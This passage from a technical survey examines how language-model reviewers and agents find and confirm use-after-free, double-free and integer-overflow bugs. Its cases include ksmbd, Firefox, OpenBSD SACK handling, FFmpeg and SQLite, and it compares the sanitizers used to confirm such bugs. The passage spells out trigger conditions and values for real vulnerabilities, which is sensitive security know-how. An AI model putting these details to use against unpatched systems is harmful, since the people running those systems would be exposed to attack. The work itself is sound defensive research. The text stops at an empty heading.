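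Slice relies on CodeQL, GitHub's system for querying source code as if it were a database. CodeQL's standard use-after-free queries found nothing in ksmbd's 26,400 lines, probably because its developers designed them to avoid false alarms. noperator wrote a much looser query, which returned 1,722 pairs of a free and a possible later use. Only the 217 pairs connected by a chain of at most three calls were kept. GPT-5 mini, a small model, then checked whether the use could follow the free and whether both involved the same object, which left nine pairs. The larger GPT-5 examined these in depth and kept one.

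It was the Kerberos bug. The pair was the free shown above and a read of `sess->user->flags` in the calling function after authentication had failed. The caller checks that `sess->user` isn't NULL, but the check passes because nothing cleared the pointer. noperator got the same bug in all ten further runs, at an average cost of $3.35. One run also returned a second suspected bug, which noperator had not checked.

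GPT-5's ten out of ten can't be compared directly with o3's eight in 100, because several things changed at once. GPT-5 is a newer model. noperator knew which bug to look for and wrote a query broad enough to catch it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method finds unknown bugs. The task was also easier, because Slice gives the model two specific lines and asks whether one can follow the other, whereas Heelan asked o3 to find a bug somewhere in 3,300 lines.

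The selection step also limits what Slice can find. None of its runs reported the logoff bug, though the kernel version noperator scanned presumably still contained it. In that bug, the free and the use occur in two threads serving separate requests, and the logoff function doesn't call the code that uses the freed record. A filter that requires a chain of calls between free and use is likely to discard such a pair before it reaches a model.

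### Treating each later use as an obligation

LeanGuard also uses a conventional program to find candidate pairs, but it restricts the language model further. Zhao and colleagues argue that a language model tends to treat a safety condition as satisfied once it can give a plausible reason. In their design, the model comments on the evidence, and a proof checker tests whether each obligation has been met.

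LeanGuard first uses a parser to list every release in a function, every later use, and anything that might make the use safe, such as clearing the pointer. For use-after-free, each use after a release is an obligation. For double-free, each release of the same object after the first is an obligation. The model receives this list and can propose additions and removals. LeanGuard accepts an addition only if it matches a line of the source code, and it blocks the removal of entries that match known risky patterns.

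Next, LeanGuard pairs each obligation with the protections that could cover it and writes these pairings as a script for Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a statement only with a complete proof. If Lean's result conflicts with the model's answer, the model can revise its answer once. LeanGuard then applies fixed rules to both to reach a verdict. It doesn't rely on Lean's result alone because an obligation can also stay unproved when the parser misreads the code.

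All three of Zhao and colleagues' baseline reviewers had missed the Bluetooth bug. The model again classified the unlock as harmless and marked it for removal from the list. LeanGuard kept the entry, found no protection between the call that could invalidate the socket and the unlock, and reported the function as vulnerable. In the corrected version, no obligation remained and LeanGuard reported the function as safe.

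Every reviewer found more lifetime errors with LeanGuard than alone. In the table, "wrong" is the share of reports that were false.

| Error | Reviewer | Recall alone | Recall with LeanGuard | Wrong alone | Wrong with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | Single reading | 0.22 | 0.39 | 39% | 33% |
| Use-after-free | Codex | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14% | 20% |
| Use-after-free | Claude Code | 0.44 | 0.55 | 16% | 22% |
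| Double-free | Single reading | 0.30 | 0.55 | 24% | 28% |
| Double-free | Codex | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14% | 23% |
| Double-free | Claude Code | 0.21 | 0.42 | 8% | 21% |

The use-after-free figures are averages of three runs, and all three reviewers showed a statistically significant improvement in F1, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct. The double-free figures come from one run on 53 faulty functions, where the best result was 29 bugs found instead of 16. The share of wrong reports was higher for the two agents, so some of the gain comes from reporting bugs more readily.

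Both restrictions on the model seem to matter. When Zhao and colleagues removed the parser and had Claude Code list the facts itself, recall on use-after-free rose to 0.70, but 42% of its reports were wrong. When they had it write the Lean script directly, 25 of 183 scripts failed and recall fell to 0.28.

LeanGuard only partly closes the gap between lifetime and bounds errors. Recall on out-of-bounds reads with LeanGuard was 0.78 to 0.85, well above any figure in the table, but about 40% of the reports of such reads were wrong.

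LeanGuard's simplifications can also make it miss lifetime errors. For use-after-free, it treats a `goto` between a release and a use as a barrier and usually drops the pair. It also drops double-free pairs separated by a barrier. If a `goto` counts as a barrier there too, LeanGuard would miss the bug in `load_settings`, where the `goto` leads straight to the second free. Lean would not flag ksmbd's logoff function either, because clearing a pointer counts as a protection and the facts that Lean checks can't describe a second thread.

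### Lifetime errors in Firefox

Heelan's figures are now out of date. In *SoK*, a survey of what models have achieved on real software, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, validated and patched vulnerabilities without human intervention. Browsers are a hard test of lifetime review because scripts on a web page can run in the middle of the browser's own functions and destroy objects those functions are using.

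*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. After twenty minutes, the model found its first bug, a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which led to 22 CVEs.

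Mozilla's (2026) security advisory for Firefox 148 labels 13 of those 22 as use-after-free, two as incorrect boundary conditions and one as integer overflow. Of the 26 individually listed bugs it credits to other people, it labels four as use-after-free, seven as incorrect boundary conditions and two as integer overflow. In the same release, then, use-after-free bugs made up more than half of Claude's finds and less than a sixth of those credited to other people.

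That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reason poorly about lifetimes, though it doesn't measure recall. The result also depended on where the team looked. They began with the JavaScript engine, and seven of the 13 lifetime errors were in JavaScript components. The labels may describe the crash rather than the root cause. One of the 13 is labelled both "JIT miscompilation" and use-after-free, which suggests that the engine's compiler generated faulty code that caused the lifetime error.

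The model could also run the browser to check suspected bugs. Ben Asher and colleagues say Claude works best with a "task verifier", a trusted tool that the agent can use to check whether it has achieved its goal. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the reports came with minimal test cases that let Mozilla's engineers reproduce the bugs quickly. In Mozilla's own earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they produced too many false positives to be practical.

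Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, describes 12 bugs from a larger search with newer models. Five are lifetime failures, and three of those need only one thread. The oldest is 20 years old and is in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. While the browser holds a pointer to an entry in a hash table, a nested call to the XSLT function `key()` makes the table grow and frees the storage that contains the entry. The `table.find` example follows the same pattern.

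In the other two single-thread bugs, an operation starts a nested event loop, in which the browser pauses its current work to process other events, then resumes. One occurs when a script sets an attribute on an `<object>` element. The other is in the colour picker, where an input event lets the browser tear down the picker and free a callback that has not yet finished. No script can choose a colour for the user, so the model modified Firefox to simulate the choice in its test.

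Getting a program into the right state can be the hardest part of confirming a use-after-free or double-free. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports a use-after-free in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, that an attacker could trigger over a network. The bug, CVE-2026-28982, had been there for more than a decade. Ordinary traffic never triggered it because existing implementations of the protocol wouldn't send the unusual sequence of messages required, so the agent wrote its own implementation of one side.

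### Lifetime or concurrency?

The other two lifetime failures that Mozilla describes are race conditions. One corrupts reference counts in IndexedDB, the browser's storage system. The other is in WebTransport, a networking feature, where the model's test supplied thousands of certificate hashes so that a copying loop ran long enough for the race to occur.

A Linux bug found by Bajaj and colleagues makes it easier to separate the lifetime problem from the timing problem. Linux can bond several network interfaces into one and broadcast each packet on all of them. The function that does this sends a copy of the packet on every interface except the last, which gets the original. Once the function sends the original, it may no longer use it. The function decided which interface was last by checking the current end of a list that another thread could change.

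Suppose the bond has interfaces A and B. The function sends a copy on A and the original on B, which is last. Before the loop ends, another thread adds interface C. The loop goes on to C, finds that C is now last, and tries to send the original again, although the kernel may already have freed it. The fix for this bug, CVE-2026-31419, changes one line:

```c
- if (bond_is_last_slave(bond, slave)) {
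+ if (i + 1 == slaves_count) {
```

The function now compares its position with a count taken before the loop, so only one interface can be last. The old code was correct with a single thread, so the difficulty comes from concurrency. The root-cause class is still lifetime, because the fix restores the rule that the function gives up the packet once. A list that changes during a loop could also cause a bounds error if a program allocated an array for the old number of interfaces and then filled it from the new list.

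Fuzzing and code review missed the bug for more than four years. As with the OpenEXR bug, coverage gave fuzzers little guidance, because the two threads ran only code the fuzzers had already covered until the race occurred. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 identified related functions on the sending and configuration sides and directed the fuzzer towards them. The resulting crash report showed a use-after-free but no reliable way to reproduce it. The agent suspected a race, wrote test programs that failed many times, and confirmed the cause after several hours.

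There is little evidence that threads make lifetime errors harder for a model to recognise when it can read the code for both threads. When Heelan gave o3 all 12,000 lines, it found the single-thread Kerberos bug in one run of 100 and also reported the two-thread logoff bug. These numbers are tiny, and Zhao and colleagues don't separate thread-dependent bugs in their results, so their low recall could come from threads or from the difficulty of tracking lifetimes. But the 20-year-old XSLT bug and the double-free in `load_settings` involve no concurrency. They are hard to spot because the free can be inside a call that looks harmless, which makes lifetimes hard to track even without threads.

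Concurrency matters more when a reviewer tries to confirm a bug. A single-thread bug normally appears every time the program receives the right input, but a race also needs the right timing. A sanitizer can report the race only if that timing occurs during the run. An agent that discards everything it can't reproduce will therefore discard some real races, and its findings will make thread-dependent bugs look rarer than they are.

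A formal proof could show that a particular concurrency bug exists without waiting for a run with the timing that triggers it. In *Mizzle* (2026), language models write such proofs in a machine-checkable form. The evaluation used examples from DataRaceBench, a public collection of programs with known races, and data structures into which the researchers had inserted errors. It measured whether models could prove a bug they had been given, and at what cost. It did not measure how well they find bugs, though the researchers also discovered two previously unknown bugs with the approach.

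## Reviewing code for integer overflow and truncation

To find integer errors, a reviewer traces each number that the program uses as a size, an index or a loop limit. The reviewer writes down the type and range of every value used to compute it, notes any conversions between types, and works out the most extreme values an outsider can supply. The reviewer then calculates the result as the machine would, in a fixed number of bits. Finally, the reviewer checks how the program uses the result, because a wrong number does more harm when passed to `malloc`, where it can corrupt memory, than when printed in a log message.

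### One bad pair of values

This function loads a list of items from a file:

```c
uint8_t *load_items(FILE *f) {
    uint16_t count = read_u16(f);          /* number of items */
    uint16_t width = read_u16(f);          /* bytes per item */
    if (count > 4096 || width > 16)
        return NULL;
    uint16_t total = count * width + 8;    /* 8-byte header */
    uint8_t *buf = malloc(total);
    if (!buf)
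        return NULL;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        read_item(f, buf + 8 + i * width, width);
    return buf;
}
```

Whoever made the file can set `count` and `width` to anything from 0 to 65,535. The check limits them to 4,096 items of 16 bytes each. C converts both numbers to `int`, normally 32 bits wide, before multiplying them, so the arithmetic is exact and the largest possible result is 4,096 × 16 + 8 = 65,544. But `total` is 16 bits wide and holds at most 65,535, so 65,544 is stored as 65,544 − 65,536 = 8. The program allocates eight bytes, and the loop writes 65,536 bytes starting immediately after them.

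The other 69,648 pairs of values that pass the check are safe. For example, the total is 65,528 with 4,095 items of 16 bytes and 61,448 with 4,096 items of 15 bytes, and both totals fit. If the programmer had written `count >= 4096`, every pair that passed would be safe. The simplest fix is to make `total` a 32-bit variable. The bug's root-cause class is integer and its crash class is bounds.

### What C does when a number doesn't fit

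The result depends on the types involved.

| Event | Example | Result | What C specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | 2,147,483,647 + 1 in a 32-bit `int` | Unpredictable | Undefined |
| Unsigned wraparound | 5 − 8 in a `uint32_t` | 4,294,967,293 | Remainder modulo 2^32 |
| Truncation, unsigned | 70,000 stored in a `uint16_t` | 4,464 | Remainder modulo 2^16 |
| Truncation, signed | 40,000 stored in an `int16_t` | Usually −25,536 | The compiler's choice |
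| Signed to unsigned | −1 converted to `uint32_t` | 4,294,967,295 | Remainder modulo 2^32 |

Signed overflow is undefined in C, which means the standard places no requirements on a program once it occurs, so compilers can assume it never happens. Suppose a programmer guards a signed length with `if (len + 100 < len)`, expecting the sum to turn negative if it overflows. Without overflow the condition is never true, so the compiler may delete the test. A reviewer can then see a check in the source that the compiled program doesn't contain.

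Unsigned wraparound is easy to miss because it is well defined, so compilers usually don't warn about it. The programmer may still not have intended it.

Some integer conversions are invisible in the source. If `a` and `b` are both `uint16_t`, C converts them to `int` before computing `a * b`. The largest product, 65,535 × 65,535 = 4,294,836,225, is too big for a 32-bit `int`, so multiplying two unsigned variables can cause a signed overflow. Comparisons can also convert their operands. If a signed `len` is −1, the check `if (len > 64)` doesn't reject it, and a later call to `memcpy` converts it to an enormous length. With a 64-byte buffer, `if (len > sizeof(buf))` does reject it, but only by accident, because `sizeof` gives an unsigned number and C converts −1 to a large unsigned number to match.

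The reviewer also has to know which platform the program is for. A `long` has 64 bits on 64-bit Linux but 32 on 64-bit Windows, so the same line can be correct on one and wrong on the other.

### Sequence numbers in OpenBSD

The networking code in the OpenBSD operating system had an integer error for 27 years, until Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026. The error was in a calculation that programmers use on purpose and that nearly always gives the right answer.

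TCP numbers the bytes it sends with 32-bit sequence numbers that return to 0 after 4,294,967,295. An ordinary `<` would put byte 10 before byte 4,294,967,290, even when byte 10 comes 16 bytes later in the stream. OpenBSD instead checks whether `a` comes before `b` with `(int)(a - b) < 0`. Here 4,294,967,290 − 10 = 4,294,967,280, which becomes −16 as a signed 32-bit number, so the check correctly puts byte 4,294,967,290 first. This works as long as the two bytes are less than 2^31 bytes apart in the stream, which they always are in real traffic.

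In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets a receiver report which ranges of bytes have arrived so that the sender resends only the missing ones. The kernel keeps a linked list of the missing ranges, called holes. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the kernel checked that the end of a reported range was within the data it had sent, but it didn't check the start.

Suppose the only hole starts at byte 1,000 and the highest byte acknowledged so far is 2,000. A range arrives whose start is 2^31 + 1,500, or 2,147,485,148. The kernel makes two comparisons:

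(int)(2,147,485,148 − 1,000) = −2,147,483,148, so the start comes before the hole

(int)(2,000 − 2,147,485,148) = −2,147,483,148, so the start comes after byte 2,000

This number passes both the test for being below 1,000 and the test for being above 2,000, which no ordinary number could do. The first result lets the kernel delete the hole. The second makes it try to add a new hole after the last one in the list. Because the list is now empty, the kernel writes through a null pointer and the machine crashes. A comment in the source code wrongly described the pointer to the last hole as "not NULL".

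OpenBSD (2026) fixed the bug on 25 March by ignoring any range that starts before the first unacknowledged byte, and by testing the pointer before adding a hole. The pointer test alone would have prevented this crash, but the kernel would still have acted on a wrong comparison. The range check keeps the numbers close enough for the subtraction in that comparison to work, so the root cause is an integer error. The crash itself is a null-pointer write, which is neither a bounds nor a lifetime error.

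OpenBSD stores sequence numbers as unsigned integers, so the subtraction wraps as the standard requires, and the result becomes negative only when it is converted to `int`. Carlini and colleagues call this a signed integer overflow, but strictly it is not one, so a tool that checks for signed overflow would not report it.

One of about a thousand runs found the bug. Together, the runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

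### A reserved number in FFmpeg

Mythos Preview's FFmpeg bug also involves a value that normal data never reaches. The 32-bit slice counter has no upper limit, so it can reach 65,535, the number that marks an empty entry in the H.264 decoder's 16-bit table. The decoder consults the table when it smooths the edges between blocks, because it may use a neighbouring block's pixels only if both are in the same slice. The relevant steps, simplified, are:

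```c
memset(table, -1, size);              /* each 16-bit entry: 65,535 */
/* ... */
table[block] = slice_num;             /* keeps 16 of 32 bits */
/* ... */
if (table[neighbour] == slice_num)    /* same slice? */
```

The first line marks every entry as empty by filling the table with bytes of value 255, so each 16-bit entry holds 65,535. Some of these entries stand for blocks outside the picture, and a false match with one of them makes the decoder write out of bounds.

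The dangerous slice number is 65,535, which the narrowing assignment stores without loss. A reviewer who notices the assignment will probably test 65,536 instead, because truncation begins there. *ffmpeg h 264 decoder slice table sentinel collision*, a code-level analysis, shows that the decoder compares the 16-bit table entry with the full slice number. For slice 65,536 the table stores 0, which doesn't equal 65,536, so the decoder wrongly concludes that the slice's own blocks belong to a different slice. That might spoil the smoothing but shouldn't cause an out-of-bounds write.

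The bug's class is debatable. The best case for calling it an integer error is the −1 in the first line. No slice can have the number −1, so it would be a safe marker, but an unsigned 16-bit entry stores it as 65,535, which a slice can have. If the programmer meant 65,535, however, the mistake was forgetting to limit the counter. Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to the code's first version in 2003, seven years before a reorganisation made it dangerous.

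Carlini and colleagues do not describe the fix. Rejecting frames with more than 65,535 slices would be enough, because slices are numbered from 0 and the highest number would then be 65,534. The bug writes only a few bytes out of bounds on the heap, and they doubt that anyone could turn it into a working attack.

### A column index in SQLite

In CVE-2025-6965, a bug in SQLite, the conversion is visible on a single line. When a query computes sums or counts, SQLite builds a list of the columns the query mentions, and each mention stores its position in that list:

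```c
int k;                     /* position in the list, 32 bits */
/* ... */
pExpr->iAgg = (i16)k;      /* keeps 16 bits, signed */
```

Conversion to a signed 16-bit integer leaves position 32,767 unchanged but turns 32,768 into −32,768. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a debug build then fails an assertion, while a release build uses the negative number as an array index, first to read and then to write. The root cause is an integer error, but the crash is classed as a bounds error.

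The possible loss of information in `(i16)k` is easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether `k` can get high enough to cause it. SQLite already had a column limit that can never exceed 32,767, but it didn't apply the limit to this list. A reviewer who knew about the limit could reasonably have assumed that it applied and judged the conversion safe. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025) describes the fault as a number of terms that could exceed the number of columns available.

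The fix, which AlmaLinux reproduces in its own package, applies the existing limit to the list and stops with an error if a query exceeds it. The developers added assertions that the position fits in 16 bits and widened three related fields from 16 to 32 bits. They left `iAgg` itself at 16 bits, which is safe because `k` now has a limit.

This bug is weaker evidence about models than the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs are. The CVE record credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Joyce (2025) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers already knew of the bug and were about to use it, and that Google identified it by combining threat intelligence with Big Sleep. Joyce adds that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. People therefore seem to have narrowed the search before Big Sleep started, though Joyce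 doesn't say by how much.

### Noticing and solving

A reviewer needs two abilities to find bugs like these. *Noticing* means seeing that a calculation could go wrong. *Solving* means finding values that make it go wrong and pass every earlier check, or showing that no such values exist. In `load_items`, anyone who knows the types can notice that the sum might not fit in `total`, but solving requires finding the values 4,096 and 16.

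There is little direct evidence on how well models do exact machine arithmetic. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI reasoning model and DeepSeek R1 a short C program with a sum that comes close to the 32-bit limit but never exceeds it. All three models reported an integer overflow. ESBMC, a conventional code checker that uses a constraint solver, showed in 0.73 seconds that the sum doesn't overflow. The models identified the sum as large but didn't calculate it. This test covered only one program and three models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

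Semgrep tested five newer models on the OpenBSD function alone. In most of the 40 runs, the models named the missing check on the start of the range and the null pointer. Only four runs are marked as naming a third component, apparently the wraparound. The crash requires the wraparound, because without it no value satisfies both comparisons. One DeepSeek run mentioned all three components but still concluded that the code was safe.

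An agent can use tools to help find the values that trigger an integer error. For `load_items`, it could write a loop that tries all 69,649 permitted pairs in a fraction of a second. The agents that searched OpenBSD and FFmpeg could run the program, add debugging code and use a debugger, so the bugs they found don't show how much of the arithmetic Mythos Preview could have done unaided. The ability to test guesses may also help explain why integer errors are a large share of the bugs that REVELIO confirmed.

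Trying every value is impractical when the ranges are large. Two unrestricted 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. A constraint solver instead treats the inputs as unknowns. The user writes the checks and the calculation as equations, and the solver either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes how this works in a tool that checks compilers. The solver represents each number as a row of bits and turns the arithmetic into a circuit of true-or-false values. These circuits are especially slow to solve for operations such as multiplying two unknowns, which is common in size calculations.

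Loops also slow ESBMC down. Tihanyi and colleagues wrote a second program with a loop of a billion steps. A language model could easily identify it as safe, but ESBMC took 46 seconds to check the first million steps and would have needed about 12.7 hours for the rest.

The solver's answer also depends on how the code is translated into equations. In *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), a language model translates C conditions for the solver Z3, which then decides whether the program could take a suspicious path. The format in the prompt declares numbers as `Int`, which in Z3 is a mathematical integer that has no maximum and never wraps.

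For many kinds of bug this makes no difference, but it can hide an integer error. Suppose a reviewer uses Z3 to check whether the buffer in `load_items` can be smaller than the items that go into it. With `Int` variables, Z3 finds no solution, because count × width + 8 is never less than count × width. If the translation cuts the total to 16 bits, as the C code does, Z3 finds a solution, the pair 4,096 and 16. The OpenBSD comparisons also have no solution with `Int` variables, because no mathematical integer is both below 1,000 and above 2,000. A system that discards reports when the solver finds no solution would then discard real bugs.

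With either tool, someone still has to choose which calculation to check, work out which variables an outsider controls, and find the earlier checks. If the equations leave out a check in another function, the solver may return values that can never reach the code.

### Overflows that can't happen or do no harm

A typical false report describes an overflow that an earlier limit makes impossible. If `load_items` rejected counts of 4,096 or more, `total` could never exceed 65,528. The multiplication and the narrow variable would look just as suspicious, and a model that noticed them without checking the limit would still report an overflow.

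*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, 2026) tested a review system on short synthetic programs, each with a faulty and a repaired version. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 reviewed each version, and a smaller model checked their reports. The system caught every faulty function, but it also flagged 7 of the 10 functions with repaired integer overflows. It flagged 14 of 20 with repaired bounds errors and 10 of 13 with repaired use-after-free or double-free errors. With samples this small, the results give no reason to think that integer errors attract more false reports than bounds or lifetime errors. The system flagged only 1 of 9 functions with repaired null-pointer errors. Wang's explanation is that those repairs add an obvious check, whereas the others leave the code looking much as it did before.

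A model asked to dismiss false reports may also discard real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system in which a model builds a test harness around a small part of the program, under restrictions meant to stop it from hiding a real bug, but doesn't make the final decision. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision itself, it removed more false alarms but also discarded 11 to 18 of the confirmed bugs.

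Other reports correctly identify a wraparound but wrongly treat it as a bug. Many programs measure time with a 32-bit counter of milliseconds, which returns to 0 after about 50 days. If an operation starts at 4,294,967,000 and ends at 200, the unsigned subtraction 200 − 4,294,967,000 wraps and gives 496, the correct number of milliseconds. OpenBSD's comparison also relies on wraparound, so a reviewer who has learned to accept such subtractions could easily have accepted that comparison too.

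How much a real overflow matters also depends on who can trigger it. SQLite's developers argue that every vulnerability reported in their software requires an attacker who can run arbitrary SQL or make an application open a malicious database file, and that few applications allow either. A reviewer of a program that uses SQLite would therefore check whether outsiders can write their own queries before treating CVE-2025-6965 as urgent. An outsider needs only a TCP connection to the machine to trigger the OpenBSD bug. Even so, Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks the bug has probably never caused a crash in practice, and OpenBSD listed the patch as a reliability fix.

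## Confirming a suspected bug by running the program

Anthropic searched for memory corruption partly because it is relatively easy to confirm by running the code, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. But some memory errors are much easier to confirm than others. A write just past the end of an array produces a clear report, while a multiplication that wraps around or a badly timed `free` may produce none.

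### AddressSanitizer: bounds and lifetime errors

AddressSanitizer is the main tool for both classes. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*, describe how it keeps a map called shadow memory, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes, a number from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, and a negative number means that it may use none. The compiler inserts a check of this map before each memory access. For an eight-byte access, it looks like this:

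```c
shadow = (address >> 3) + offset;
if (*shadow != 0)
    report_and_stop(address);
```

To catch bounds errors, a special version of `malloc` leaves a strip of forbidden memory, called a redzone, on each side of every block. The compiler also adds redzones around local arrays and global variables. In the original version, redzones were at least 32 bytes wide. SQLite's write to position −2 of `aIdx` would land eight bytes before the array, inside a redzone. `load_items` writes the first item immediately after the eight-byte block, also in forbidden memory.

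To catch lifetime errors, a special version of `free` marks the whole block as forbidden and puts it in a quarantine, a queue of blocks that `malloc` may not reuse yet. Accessing the block through a dangling pointer or freeing it again then triggers a report.

Both methods have gaps. An out-of-bounds access that jumps over the redzone may land in another live object and go undetected, because the shadow memory marks that object as accessible. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a write to position 500 of a 100-byte array that has a 1,000-byte array next to it. Integer errors are especially likely to cause such jumps, because a wrapped or truncated index is often far from the right value. SQLite's truncated column position of −32,768 points at least 32 kilobytes before the start of its array. A loop that runs off the end of an object one element at a time hits the redzone first.

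AddressSanitizer also misses an overflow from one field of a structure into the next, since there are no redzones between fields. Google listed a check for such overflows in slides from 2016, but LLVM's manual, *AddressSanitizer*, does not include them among the errors that the tool detects.

The quarantine holds a limited amount of memory. In another example from Serebryany and colleagues, a program frees a one-megabyte block, then allocates and frees 256 megabytes, which pushes the first block out of the quarantine. The next one-megabyte allocation may reuse the same bytes, and AddressSanitizer then misses a write through the old pointer. According to a comment in *asan_flags.inc*, the file that defines AddressSanitizer's settings, a smaller quarantine makes such misses more likely. Micay (2016) pointed out on a security mailing list that double-free detection has the same limit. A tester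 can enlarge the quarantine, but a long delay between the `free` and the use still makes a lifetime error harder to catch.

When AddressSanitizer reports a bug, it is almost always real. LLVM's manual tells users who suspect a false alarm to look again, though the newer version makes an exception for one check, on C++ containers, which is prone to false alarms. AddressSanitizer's report shows the calls that led to the bad access, the size of the memory block, where the program allocated it and, for a lifetime error, where the program freed it. For `load_items`, the report would name a heap overflow, but it would also show a block of only eight bytes, which directs a reader to the size calculation.

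### Integer errors that raise no alarm

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks arithmetic directly. According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, its default group of checks covers signed overflow, shifts by too many bits, and array indices where the compiler knows the array's size. The group leaves out unsigned wraparound, truncation and changes of sign because none of these is undefined behaviour.

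The default checks would therefore miss most of the integer errors described so far. The picture loader's multiplication is unsigned, and `load_items` truncates its total. A tester can turn on extra checks that report both. But the truncation checks apply only to implicit conversions, so they would not report SQLite's `(i16)k`, which is an explicit cast.

The extra checks also report a lot of harmless code. For example, a loop that begins `while (count--)` wraps an unsigned counter when it finishes, and LLVM has an option to silence reports about this pattern. OpenBSD's comparison of sequence numbers would produce even more reports, because the subtraction `a - b` wraps whenever `a` is smaller, which happens all the time in normal traffic. A tester would have no easy way to pick out the harmful one.

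Without these checks, the tester sees an integer error only when the wrong number causes visible damage, usually a bad memory access, so many integer errors have a bounds crash class. They are also harder to confirm, because the input must both trigger the arithmetic error and lead the program to the bad access. This is easy in the picture loader, where two numbers in a header are enough. But if a program counts real items with a 32-bit counter, making the counter wrap takes more than four billion items, and few test setups accept a file that large. The OpenBSD bug needs no sanitizer because it crashes the machine.

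A test system that only checks for crashes can miss integer errors that UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first error, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer by default prints a message for most errors and lets the program continue. Setting an option makes it stop the program instead.

### Threads, uninitialised memory and kernels

AddressSanitizer can report a race between a `free` and a use only if the `free` comes first during the test. Serebryany and colleagues say that it may sometimes detect such races but is not guaranteed to. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them changes it. It can report an unsynchronised `free` and use even if the use came first, but both have to occur in the run. According to LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, it typically slows a program down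 by 5 to 15 times, against about 2 times for AddressSanitizer. ThreadSanitizer also misses lifetime errors that involve no data race. For example, even when a lock protects every access, one thread can free an object between two uses by another.

MemorySanitizer reports uses of uninitialised values. These are a separate kind of mistake from bounds, lifetime and integer errors, but the tool also treats freed memory as uninitialised, so it can report a use-after-free as a use of an uninitialised value. According to LLVM, it treats C++ objects the same way after their destructors have run. All of a program's code, including libraries, must be built with the same checks, which rules the tool out for many projects.

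Operating-system kernels need their own sanitizers. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* describes a detector that finds out-of-bounds and use-after-free bugs and has three modes. The mode meant for debugging works much like AddressSanitizer and significantly increases run time and memory use. A lighter mode, which tags pointers, runs only on 64-bit Arm processors.

| Error | Tool that reports it | What the test run must contain | What escapes |
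|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | AddressSanitizer, KASAN | An input that reaches the access with a bad index or length | Accesses that land in another live object |
| Lifetime, one thread | AddressSanitizer, KASAN | A `free` and then a use, in the same run | Uses after the block has left the quarantine |
| Lifetime, several threads | AddressSanitizer, KASAN, ThreadSanitizer | Both operations, usually in the harmful order | Orderings that never occur in the run |
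| Signed overflow | UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Extreme operands | Little, once the line runs |
| Unsigned wraparound, truncation | AddressSanitizer, after the damage | Extreme operands and a route to a bad access | Wrong numbers that cause no bad access |

These differences affect any measurement that counts only confirmed bugs. Suppose a reviewer suspects a share *s* of the real bugs in a class and can confirm a share *c* of those it suspects. Then

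recall = *s* × *c*

If *s* is 0.8 for both bounds and lifetime errors, but *c* is 0.9 for bounds errors and 0.5 for lifetime errors, recall is 72% for bounds errors and 40% for lifetime errors. The model is equally good at recognizing both classes in this example, so the whole gap comes from confirmation.

### How REVELIO confirms a bug

In REVELIO, a system that Hou and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the code and proposes bugs. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tries to build a PoV for each bug, and a sanitizer checks whether it worked.

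REVELIO runs the cheap model on each file several times with different questions, such as how the file's features interact or which arguments are unchecked. This produces many duplicates, so REVELIO pairs suspected bugs that overlap in the source and share a CWE number, then uses a model to check whether each pair has the same root cause. It then searches the project's compiled test harnesses for the function in question, because a harness that doesn't contain the function can't trigger the bug. It ranks the remaining suspected bugs by whether a harness reaches them, how serious they are and how confident the model is.

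The stronger model works on one suspicion at a time. It can use a shell, a tool that runs an input under the sanitizer, and a command to finish. It reads the harness to learn the input format, writes a Python script that generates a test file, runs the test, and revises the script based on the sanitizer's output. By default, REVELIO takes the five highest-ranked suspicions and allows up to five tests for each. When the model reports success, REVELIO reruns the input in a fresh process and accepts the bug only if the sanitizer reports it. This guards against claims based on a misread log or an old crash.

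The input must also reach the program the way an outsider's data would. REVELIO rejects any PoV that depends on a debugger, calls to internal functions or changes to the source code. These rules prevent many unrealistic reports, but they can exclude real lifetime errors. For example, REVELIO would have rejected the test for Firefox's colour-picker bug because the test needed a modified browser.

### The benchmark results

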